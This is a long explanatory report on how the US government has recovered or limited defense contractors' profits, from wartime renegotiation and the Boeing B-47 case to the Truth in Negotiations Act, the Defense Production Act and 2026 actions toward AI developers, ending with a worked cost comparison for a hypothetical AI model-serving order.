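Tax greatly weakened the incentive to save money under a fixed price. If the invented aircraft company saves $100,000, it keeps $19,000 after tax. If a board later takes half the saving, the company keeps $9,500, and if the board takes all of it, the company keeps nothing. Renegotiation could therefore cost the company at most 19 cents of each dollar saved, though for a manager deciding whether to try a risky new method, 19 cents might still be much better than nothing.

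The same arithmetic meant that unnecessary spending cost the owners little. If the company spends $100,000 on staff comforts, the owners lose only $19,000 after tax. Jack and Heintz, which made equipment for Army planes, became notorious in 1942 for giving its workers free lunches, vacations and the use of company resorts, as well as very high pay. After a congressional committee publicized its profits, the company cut $10 million from the price of $50 million in outstanding contracts. Taxes may have encouraged the spending, but the company might also have used the benefits to attract and keep workers.

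Aircraft companies kept looking for savings. The chamber reported that one company cut a department's staff by 39 percent after an industry survey compared how plants used their workers. Another plant saved more than a million hours of labor in 1943 by lending idle workers to busy departments. The companies also shared discoveries they would normally have kept secret, including Douglas's research on the shape of wings and tails.

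These examples come from the industry's own plea and do not show how much waste remained. They also have explanations other than profit. Labor was scarce, so a company that wanted to meet its delivery schedule had to save hours whatever the tax rate. Practice also reduced the hours. Heavy taxes may even have made it easier to share methods, because a company that kept little of the gain from a better method lost less by giving it to a rival.

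The effects of the tax and of renegotiation are especially hard to separate. Congress started renegotiation in April 1942 and raised the tax to 90 percent that October, while most companies were gaining experience and the government was changing how it distributed materials. A fair test would compare similar factories under different profit rules, but all the large aircraft makers came under the same two laws.

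Some companies said the boards failed to reward efficiency. Defoe, in *Harry J. Defoe — testimony*, argued that his shipyard had built ships for $90,000 less apiece than any other builder, and that the Navy had recognized this by ordering 28 more vessels for $89.5 million. He asked why renegotiation should not reward efficiency too, and thought 3 percent after tax was a reasonable profit for such a yard. His account shows that a company could still gain from low costs by winning more work, even if it kept little of each saving. That incentive mattered less for an aircraft company that already had all the orders it could fill.

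In 1951, Congress was preparing a stronger law to replace the limited one it had passed in 1948, and senators doubted that the House bill gave companies enough reason to cut costs. The Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation Act of 1951* (1951) required the new board to give efficient companies favorable recognition.

The government rewarded copper production more directly, giving each producer a quota and paying an extra 17 cents a pound for anything above it. In 1943 these payments cost almost $25 million. Losman and colleagues cite an estimate that a higher price for all copper would have cost another $137.6 million. The method worked because a pound of copper from one mine was much like a pound from another. It would have been harder to set a fair quota for an aircraft whose design kept changing.

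Germany linked its profits tax to costs, according to Wilson's summary of an account by Under Secretary of War Patterson. Officials grouped suppliers by cost and set one price for each group. Companies in the lowest-cost group paid no excess-profits tax and had better access to materials and labor, while high-cost producers were the first to lose orders. This gave companies a much stronger reason to cut costs than the American tax did, but the summary has no figures showing whether German costs fell faster.

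## Renegotiation in peacetime and why it ended in 1979

Congress let renegotiation lapse at the end of 1945 and revived it in May 1948, in a law that funded new military aircraft. The Renegotiation Act of 1948 dealt with airplane contracts under the Secretary of Defense, according to the U.S. Code, and Congress later extended it to other defense purchases. Congress was apparently restoring a safeguard before orders grew, rather than responding to high profits. *The Jet Makers* describes the aircraft industry of those years as unprofitable overall, and its prices as high but not excessive.

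Military aircraft orders grew quickly after war broke out in Korea in June 1950. When China entered the war, President Truman called for 15,000 planes, five times as many as American factories had built for the military that year. The Air Force settled its buying program in a single all-night meeting in January 1951, and the services sometimes took two years to turn a preliminary letter into a full contract. In March 1951 Congress passed a much broader renegotiation law. *Mason & Hanger-Silas Mason Co. v. United States* (1975), a U.S. Court of Claims ruling on an ammunition maker, explains the reasoning behind the law, which was that buyers in a rapid buildup care mainly about volume and have no time for careful pricing.

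### The Renegotiation Board and the courts

The 1948 act had assigned renegotiation to three boards, one each for the Army, Navy and Air Force. Smith reports that many people thought the process had become loose and ineffective. The 1951 act therefore created the Renegotiation Board, an agency outside the departments that bought the weapons. The President appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The Board still had ties to those departments, because the service secretaries had helped choose the first members, some of whom had served on earlier boards.

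The Board kept the wartime method of judging a company's defense business for the whole year against a list of factors. The Senate Finance Committee wanted to exempt companies with up to $500,000 a year in defense sales, because a limit of $100,000 would create about five times the work for little extra money. Congress first set the threshold at $250,000, then raised it to $500,000 in 1953 and $1 million in 1956.

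As under the 1944 law, a company that rejected the Board's figure could ask the Tax Court to decide the amount afresh. The judge could set a higher figure than the Board's, and the company had to prove that its profits were reasonable. Of the 120 cases closed by mid-1968, judges decided 32. They kept the Board's figure in 17, lowered it in 13 and raised it in 2. The other 88 cases ended in settlement or dismissal.

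In the 1970s renegotiation cases went to the Court of Claims, which put the burden of proof on the government. One involved Mason & Hanger, which ran four government-owned ammunition plants. In 1967 it made a profit of $2.7 million, and the Board wanted $500,000 back. The profit was only 2.4 percent of the company's receipts but about 45 percent of its net worth.

### What aircraft companies gave back

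From 1950 to 1955 the ten leading airframe makers earned $586 million and refunded $53 million, or about 9 percent, according to figures the Board gave Congress. Their combined net worth still more than doubled, rising by $338 million, and the government provided $533 million of plant and equipment for them to use. The Board concluded that the refunds had not endangered any of the ten. The figures support this, though they do not show whether each refund was fair.

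Some companies settled, and others went to the U.S. Tax Court. McDonnell made $10.1 million on $91.6 million of sales in its 1951 fiscal year and agreed to return $1.45 million, according to *McDonnell Aircraft Corp. v. United States*, a later tax case. *North American Aviation, Inc. v. Renegotiation Board* (1962), in the Tax Court, concerned $6 million that the Board found excessive for 1953 and $14 million for 1954. Temco Aircraft disputed $750,000 for 1952 and $3.5 million for 1953, and its successor lost on both years in the same court in *LTV Aerospace Corp. v. Renegotiation Board* (1968).

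### Boeing's profits for 1952

The best-known dispute was over Boeing's 1952 profits. The Board's Los Angeles office had cleared them, but in December 1955 the full Board found $9.8 million excessive. Boeing's president, William Allen, said there was "no surer way to kill incentive" than for one branch of government to offer higher earnings and another to take them away. At the trial the government raised its claim to $20 million.

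According to the U.S. Tax Court's 1962 decision in *Boeing Co. v. Renegotiation Board*, Boeing began 1952 with a book net worth of $57.8 million and made $56.7 million before tax on its defense work that year, a return of 98 percent. Over 60 percent of the profit came from the B-47, the first swept-wing jet bomber. At the Wichita factory where Boeing built the B-47, the company owned $2.4 million of plant and equipment and used another $34.9 million of the government's free of charge.

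Most of the bombers came under an incentive contract. Boeing received:

- a fee of 8 percent of a target cost, including half a percentage point for helping Lockheed and Douglas build the same bomber;
- a fifth of any saving below the target.

Boeing paid a fifth of any costs above the target, up to 125 percent of the target, and all costs beyond that. The two sides agreed on the target in November 1952, after Boeing had finished the first 100 bombers.

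Boeing asked for credit for its efficiency. Across the industry, costs fell by an average of 20 percent each time output doubled, but Boeing's fell by 35 percent. It did this with a largely new workforce while making about 2,000 changes to the bomber in a single year. It also asked for credit for risk, because the government could cancel its contracts without notice and the Wichita plant had shrunk from more than 20,000 workers to about 1,200 after the Second World War. Boeing also argued that the court should compare its profit with its sales rather than its book net worth, because net worth left out the skill of its designers.

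The court accepted much of this. It rejected the Board's complaints about Boeing's work on the B-47, though it faulted the company for delivering only 22 of 36 bombers of an older type. It valued Boeing's know-how at least as highly as all the assets on the company's books, which reduced the return to about 50 percent. The average return was 22 percent for all manufacturers and, before renegotiation, about 44 percent for six aircraft makers with no long-term debt.

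The court gave Boeing less credit for risk. Because the government was repaying the company's costs, the court saw no significant danger of a loss. It did recognize a commercial risk, because Boeing had taught two competitors to build a forerunner of jet airliners. But it refused to judge the profit against sales, since that would ignore how much of the plant belonged to the government, and it said Boeing had been partly a manager rather than a manufacturer.

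The court found $13 million excessive, a third more than the Board's original figure. That left Boeing $43.7 million before tax, or about 38 percent of its net worth by the court's measure. The court did not show in its opinion how it had arrived at $13 million. An appeals court dismissed Boeing's petition for review in 1963, and the Supreme Court declined in 1964 to hear the case.

The court's reasoning was weakest on the incentive contract, which paid Boeing a fee of 8 percent of the target cost plus 20 percent of any savings below the target. The court objected that basing the fee on the target rewarded a high target, which is true until the two sides agree on one. Raising the target by $1 million would have brought Boeing another $80,000 in fee and $200,000 as its share of the apparent saving. But the court also held that the contract gave no real incentive to cut costs until savings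 approached 40 percent, which confused the size of the fee with the reward for saving. Once the target was final, the fee was fixed, and Boeing kept 20 cents of every dollar it saved. If the fee had been 8 percent of the actual cost, as the court thought it should be, Boeing would have lost 8 cents of fee for each dollar saved, reducing its reward to 12 cents.

The court also refused to count as a cost $1.7 million that Boeing had spent that year on a prototype jet, which it was building because the Air Force had declined to order one. The prototype led to the 707 airliner and to the KC-135 tanker, which the Air Force got two years sooner than it would have if Boeing had waited for a contract. The court reasoned that the plane was a lasting asset, like a wind tunnel, and not a cost of the year's defense work.

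### Whether renegotiation discouraged savings and new designs

Aircraft companies complained most about losing their bonuses. In 1952 Boeing earned $5.8 million for beating its cost targets, less than half of what the court ordered it to refund. The Board answered that it reviewed a company's total profit and did not single out bonuses. It added that targets were often wrong, so a bonus might reward a bad estimate. *The Jet Makers* gives this some support, reporting that as late as 1969 nobody could produce evidence that incentive contracts achieved their purpose.

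The wartime worry that recovering excessive profits discouraged companies from cutting costs remained, and the Board did little to ease it. In letters to North American, Lockheed and Douglas, the Board praised their efficiency but still found their profits excessive, without putting a value on the efficiency. The Senate Finance Committee (1959) considered a House bill that would have told the Board to take account of the pricing terms in contracts. Representative Carl Vinson had opposed the idea because it would help seven airframe companies that were then fighting the Board in court. Congress left the provision out of the final law.

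The economist William Rogerson gave a different reason to let some companies earn high profits in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989). A government cannot easily contract for a good idea, because nobody can specify the idea in advance. But it can let the company with the winning design earn more than an ordinary return on production. Companies will then spend their own money on designs to compete for the extra profit, which serves as a prize. Rogerson used stock prices to estimate the size of the prize on twelve aerospace systems.

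If two companies with equal chances of winning must each spend $30 million on a design, a prize of $60 million is just enough to make competing worthwhile. If they expect a board to take back $20 million of it, each company's chance of winning is worth only $20 million, and neither should enter.

Reviewers who judged one year at a time could easily overlook such a prize. Boeing had won the B-47 in a design competition during the Second World War, but the court held that the design was not a 1952 contribution to defense because Boeing had done the work earlier. The court did give the company some credit by treating know-how as capital. Rogerson's argument does not show how large a prize should be, and it does not justify high profits for a supplier that has simply bought the only maker of a spare part.

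Defenders of the Board answered that many suppliers faced no other check on their prices. Boeing, for example, was the only company that knew how to produce the B-47, which the Air Force needed urgently. In 1966 Wilbur Mills, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, argued that the prospect of a review made companies accept prices closer to their costs, especially subcontractors that the government did not deal with directly. Between 1951 and 1968 companies made about $1.3 billion in voluntary refunds and price cuts, more than the $976 million in profits that the Board found excessive. Companies would probably have made some of these reductions anyway.

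The two sides also disagreed about whether defense profits were high. The Logistics Management Institute, a nonprofit hired by the Pentagon, found that companies earned 6.9 percent on the capital in their defense work in 1966 and 10.8 percent on the capital in their commercial work. The economist Murray Weidenbaum found that a sample of large defense contractors earned 17.5 percent on their investment from 1962 to 1965, compared with 10.6 percent for other companies. He attributed the high return to the equipment that the government supplied.

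### How the Board lost its work and its funding

The Board's yearly findings of excessive profits peaked at $167 million in fiscal 1955, when it was still reviewing profits from the Korean War. They fell below $8 million by 1962 and had risen only to $23 million by 1968, even though the Vietnam War had pushed military buying above its 1952 level. The Board blamed the decline partly on the higher sales threshold and on exemptions.

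The most disputed exemption was for standard commercial articles. A company that sold at least 35 percent of a product to nondefense buyers could leave its defense sales of that product out of the review. By mid-1968 the Board had approved $5.8 billion of these exemptions, and companies had claimed others that did not need its approval. Congress raised the requirement to 55 percent that year.

The Board's staff also fell, from 742 in 1953 to 178 in 1967. The backlog at its regional boards grew from 422 cases in 1965 to 938 in 1968, and a case typically spent about 15 months there. With so few staff and so many exemptions, the Board might have found little even if defense profits were often excessive, so the small recoveries are poor evidence that those profits were reasonable.

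By 1968 the Board had cost $53 million to run and had recovered $383 million after tax credits. Representative Charles Gubser argued that renegotiation had nevertheless lost the government $27.7 million from 1963 to 1967, once he included the cost of preparing companies' reports, which he assumed was 0.06 percent of the sales under review.

In the early 1970s some critics thought the Board too weak. Senator William Proxmire told a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing that there were serious questions about its failure to recapture excess profits. Others thought the Board discouraged efficiency. The law had always been temporary, so Congress could end the Board without a repeal. After thirteen extensions, Congress let the law lapse for work done after September 30, 1976.

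In 1978 a Senate committee concluded that the Board was ineffective and that its emphasis on profits gave companies no incentive to reduce costs. Congress gave the Board $5.26 million to shut down, available only until March 31, 1979. But Congress had not formally repealed the 1951 act, and willful failure to file a report was still a crime, so companies kept sending financial reports after the Board had closed. The Justice Department's *Renegotiation Board* (1979), a legal opinion from that August, concluded that they could stop filing. The end of the Board also brought the 1934 profit cap back into effect.

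### Proposals to revive profit recovery

The recent debate began with TransDigm, a company that buys sole suppliers of aircraft parts and raises their prices. It charged the government $7,495 for one part that cost $189 to make. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 106 parts and found profits above 15 percent, the level it counted as excess, on 105 of them. TransDigm refunded $16 million after a congressional hearing in 2019, but refused to return another $21 million after a second hearing in 2022. Its chief executive pointed out that no law or policy limited its profit.

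Ring (2024) argues in *Presidential Power Over Defense Contracts* that the President can already recover such profits under Public Law 85-804. This 1958 law lets the President authorize changes to defense contracts when they would "facilitate the national defense". Officials have generally used it to pay companies more, but its wording does not rule out paying them less. Ring also cites the example of a War Department commission that cut about $17 million from arms contracts in 1862, roughly 35 percent of the value it reviewed.

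The later history is less favorable to this reading. A 1941 law gave the government a similar power to modify contracts, but officials used it to raise payments and relied on the renegotiation acts to lower them. If the general power had been enough to lower prices, Congress would have had less need for a separate law. Ring's estimate that the Pentagon could be overpaying by at least $15 billion a year is also uncertain, because it assumes that TransDigm's pricing is typical, and most contractors do not specialize in buying up sole suppliers as TransDigm does.

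Congress has also considered loosening its controls on contract prices. Responsible Statecraft's *Cutting this much red tape, Santa comes early to weapons industry* argued that the defense policy bill for fiscal 2026 would remove most of those that remained.

Several proposals from 2026 would tighten control over contractors without recovering excessive profits. After an executive order by President Trump, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley backed a bill to make limits on contractors' share buybacks and dividends permanent, according to Breaking Defense's *Bipartisan bill would make restrictions on contractor buybacks, dividends permanent* (2026). Such limits restrict how a company uses its profit without capping the amount it earns. The Washington Post's editorial board objected to a related proposal, arguing that it would discourage investment, Semafor reported in July.

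The Senate's annual defense bill would require contractors to report large price increases, including any of more than 25 percent over the agreed bid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warren Targets Defense Price Gouging in Must-Pass Authorization* (2026). An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the Secretary renegotiate recent contracts worth $100 million or more. In this amendment, "renegotiate" means adding new terms to the contracts.

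## How the US government pays and directs AI companies now

Since renegotiation ended, the government's main protection against overpaying has been the price it agrees to at the start of a contract. When it buys AI, it often pays a fixed or commercial price without examining what the work costs the company. In 2026 its strongest interventions in the industry came outside its purchasing, when officials forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to delay a release, with no stated payment for either.

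### Contracts for AI models

On July 14, 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps by itself, for a range of military tasks. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, describes the awards as two-year contracts for prototypes.

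A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an agreement, and actual payments can be far smaller. When the department signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

OpenAI and Anthropic received "other transaction" agreements, a legal form that Congress allows for research and prototypes. Because these are not procurement contracts, most procurement law does not apply, and the two sides can write their own terms on price, audits and intellectual property. OpenAI's agreement was for a fixed amount. Officials can compare that amount with three competitors' offers and with what OpenAI charges businesses, while the buyers of the B-29 could make neither comparison.

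Civilian agencies have also bought the companies' standard products at token prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for agencies to use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. These prices are unrelated to the companies' costs or usual rates. A company might accept them to win customers who will later pay more. A renegotiation board would have found no profit to recover, but agencies that come to depend on a product may have little bargaining power when the introductory price ends.

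The government also wants to use more of these models. In a memorandum issued on June 5, 2026, President Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What the Defense Production Act can require

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest current equivalent to the wartime power to place compulsory orders. Its main powers are temporary, and Congress has renewed them at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. They lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026.

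The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a stopgap spending bill, moved the Defense Production Act's expiration date to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap bill into law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act was therefore in force at the start of December 2026, but would expire within days unless Congress acted again. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend it for five years.

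Under Title I of the act, the government can require a company to accept a contract for materials or services and to put it ahead of other work. The process has four steps:

1. **Rating:** An authorized agency puts a priority rating on its order.
2. **Acceptance:** A company that normally supplies the product must accept the order, apart from certain exceptions.
3. **Preference:** If the company cannot fill every order on time, it must delay unrated and lower-rated work.
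4. **Suppliers:** The company passes the rating on to suppliers whose goods or services it needs for the order.

Such orders are routine for military suppliers. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* reports that nearly all eligible Defense Department contracts include a clause on the act. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a guide from the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the rating system as the part of Title I that affects the most contractors.

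The Commerce Department's regulations bar a company from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. They allow it to reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.

Suppose an AI company charges businesses $1 million a month for a reserved block of computing capacity that runs its model. All its capacity is in use when the Air Force places a rated order for one block. The company may have to make another customer wait, but it can charge the Air Force the usual $1 million. It cannot use the order's urgency to ask for $1.5 million, and the Air Force cannot insist on paying $600,000.

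This rule works less well for custom work, which may have no comparable order or regular price. In 1944 the Army and Navy could set a price themselves, as they did with Lord Manufacturing. The original Defense Production Act also let the government set prices and requisition property, but Congress let both powers expire in 1953. A permanent section of the act now bars price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution.

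Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay companies to expand production, much as it paid for aircraft factories in 1940. In July 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for purchases under the act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists awards of up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Congress gave no further instructions in the law, partly because of its budget rules. Several of the October announcements came in places where Republicans faced difficult elections. The awards went to energy projects, not AI developers, but they show how much choice officials have over who receives the money.

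### The threat against Anthropic

The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI developers once, in October 2023, when President Biden required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The government bought nothing from the companies under that order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department refused to accept such restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to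 it.

A priority order probably could not have settled the dispute. Such an order clearly lets the government move ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, but Anthropic was not willing to sell Claude on the terms the department wanted. A company may also reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that a version of Claude without its usual limits was a different product, and the government could have answered that it was the same model under a different contract. No court had to decide, because the department chose the other threat.

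In March the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal court in California had found one such designation unconstitutional because it was retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

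OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the department's classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government could punish Anthropic because it had other suppliers, but the Navy had no alternative to Lord in 1944.

### The Truth in Negotiations Act

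Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 to keep companies from hiding their costs while negotiating a price. The law is now officially called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute. When it applies, the company must give the government the facts that could significantly affect the price, such as suppliers' quotes, wage rates and past production costs, and certify that they were accurate, complete and current on the day the two sides agreed. If inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data raised the price, the government can recover the difference with interest. A company that knowingly submitted false data may also owe a penalty of up to the same amount.

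Suppose the Army negotiates a contract with an AI company for a custom model, priced at 10 percent above estimated cost. The company estimates $20 million, including $12 million for computing, so the price is $22 million. But the company already has a $10 million quote for the same computing and does not disclose it. With that quote, the estimate would have been $18 million and the price $19.8 million, so the Army can recover the $2.2 million difference plus interest.

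If the company had disclosed everything and, a month later, its computing costs had fallen by $2 million, it could have kept the saving. The law corrects for misleading estimates but not for high profits, so it would have recovered nothing from the hypothetical order for 1,100 aircraft, where the first price was based on an honest estimate. Renegotiation or a price revision clause would have recovered money there.

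The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, reduced the number of contracts covered by the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA). Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) reports that the new $10 million threshold applies only to contracts signed after June 30, 2026. The authorization act also raised the thresholds for the Cost Accounting Standards, which control how a contractor divides its costs among contracts. GovWin's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2026 NDAA* lists the new thresholds.

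| Requirement | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cost data | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Cost Accounting Standards for a contract | $2.5 million | $35 million |
| Full coverage by those standards | $50 million | $100 million |

Lawyers describe the scope of the first change differently. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* mentions only defense contracts, while JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* says the $10 million threshold also applies to civilian agencies.

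### Whether AI companies fall outside the law

The law probably does not cover most of the AI sales described here. The 2025 prototype agreements are not procurement contracts. Ordinary subscriptions and paid access to a model can qualify as commercial services, which the law exempts. It also exempts contracts with enough price competition, which is easier to show when several companies offer similar models.

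Section 1826 of the authorization act exempts nontraditional defense contractors from providing certified cost data and from the federal rules on allowable costs. These are generally companies that have not held a defense contract with full Cost Accounting Standards coverage in the past year. A young AI company with few defense contracts may well qualify. According to JD Supra, whether a company qualifies depends on the facts and the contract, especially if it has both commercial and traditional government work or operates through affiliates.

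The higher threshold for full coverage also makes it easier for a company to remain nontraditional. A $60 million contract would have triggered full coverage under the old rules, but a company that wins one now may stay below the limit.

The law still applies to a negotiated contract above $10 million for custom work if the company has no competitor and no exemption. If that contract reimbursed the company's costs and paid a fixed fee, the current fee limits would also apply.

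JD Supra describes the changes as a major benefit to technology companies, which will face fewer audits and fewer lawsuits over accounting technicalities. Those burdens can keep a commercial company from selling to the government. But officials will know less about costs if competition disappears. In 1981, GAO doubted that even the older, stricter rules could restrain a supplier without competitors. An agency that has built its work around one company's model could face such a supplier, even though other companies sell similar models to new customers.

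### Access to models before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI developers to let the government examine some models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls these "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that tests their ability in cyber operations.

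A participating developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses. The order calls for protecting the company's confidential information and intellectual property, but it does not mention paying the company for access or for any delay.

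The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the executive order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Officials contrasted it with what they called the Biden administration's top-down approach and said they were working "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

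The benefit to the companies is less clear. The Congressional Research Service thought participants might get closer cooperation with defense and civilian agencies on security, but might also face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of their new duties. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts that the arrangement can work while the trade-offs for developers remain uncertain.

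The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the order could not have authorized either without support from a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls, which a statute already authorized.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

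On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's noncitizen employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

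The government cited national security. Anthropic said officials were concerned about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. It called the problem narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

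The legal basis was uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

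The harder problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, a company can "export" technology inside the United States by releasing it to a foreigner. But someone who uses Fable only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that giving someone potential access to technology did not count as releasing it.

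The department's best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had warned that Chinese companies were doing this. But the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The essay's argument is strongest for ordinary users and weaker for Anthropic employees who work with the weights, because giving those employees access probably is a release.

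The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The government let Anthropic restore the models on July 1 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

The models were therefore unavailable for almost three weeks. The government does not compensate companies for sales that export controls prevent, so Anthropic bore that loss. A company under a wartime compulsory order could sue for compensation because the government was taking its goods, but here the government only stopped Anthropic from selling its product.

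### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to limit a release but did not order it to. On June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government and the company as acting under pressure. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

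The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that these events amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and could hardly treat the request as optional. The timing supports this view but does not prove why OpenAI agreed. It is similarly hard to tell why companies agreed to wartime refunds, since officials could have imposed them anyway.

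Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the Lawfare article, so they are not independent support for the licensing argument. He acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits. The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers, who may see its terms, or whether a company in the program can share a model with foreign governments.

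Conner wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would let a company challenge an order, but he does not propose paying the company for the delay.

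## Applying the aircraft methods to an AI company's costs

The United States has not yet used a profit cap, a price revision clause or renegotiation on an AI company. A hypothetical order shows what the government would pay under each method, and how much that amount depends on what counts as a cost.

### One order under four methods

The government orders a developer to run one of its models for federal agencies for two years, with the same amount of use throughout. Serving the model, which means running it on chips to answer requests, costs $60 million in the first half-year, then $42 million, $30 million and $21 million, for a total of $153 million. The cost of serving halves each year. Neither side can predict this fall in cost when they sign, so they work from the opening cost.

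If the price is fixed at 10 percent above that cost, the company charges $66 million per half-year, or $264 million over two years, and makes a profit of $111 million. If profit were capped at 12 percent of the price, the company would keep $31.7 million. Under a price revision clause, the two sides reset the price after a year to the latest half-year's cost plus 10 percent, or $46.2 million per half-year.

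A renegotiation board would review each year separately and find a profit of $30 million in the first year and $81 million in the second. The wartime boards had no formula, so the amounts the company would keep, $15 million for the first year and $12 million for the second, are assumptions.

Under a fixed-fee contract, the government repays the actual cost and adds a fee of $24 million. This fee is 10 percent of the estimated $240 million cost, and 10 percent is the current legal limit for most military work.

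| Method | Government pays | Profit before tax | Profit on cost | Company keeps from a further $1 million saved in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, never revised | $264.0 million | $111.0 million | 73% | $1 million |
| 12 percent cap | $184.7 million | $31.7 million | 21% | Nothing |
| Fixed fee | $177.0 million | $24.0 million | 16% | Nothing |
| Price revised after a year | $224.4 million | $71.4 million | 47% | $1 million |
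| Renegotiation | $180.0 million | $27.0 million | 18% | Whatever the board allows |

The revised price costs the government $40 million to $47 million more than the cap, the fee or the board, but only the revised price guarantees that the company can keep its later savings. Revising the price every six months would lower the payment only to $211.2 million, because each new price would be based on outdated costs.

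A developer could also exploit the revision more easily than an aircraft company could. Suppose the fall from $60 million to $42 million comes from a more efficient version of the model, and the company waits to install it until after the reset. It spends $18 million more in the second half-year than it would have with the new version, but the price stays at $66 million for the next two half-years, which brings in an extra $39.6 million. The company gains $21.6 million from the delay, and the agencies might not notice because the less efficient version gives the same answers.

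### How fast the cost of running a model falls

Yearly halving is close to the slower recent measurements. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price of a token, a short piece of text, halves about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

Prices fall much faster for a fixed level of performance, since a small new model can often do what once required a large one. Epoch AI, a research group, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in data up to early 2025, depending on the task, and warned that the fastest declines might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

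The wording of the government's order could matter more than the profit percentage. If the order names a model, the company can save only by running that model more cheaply, but if the order specifies a level of performance, the company can switch to a smaller model and may save far more.

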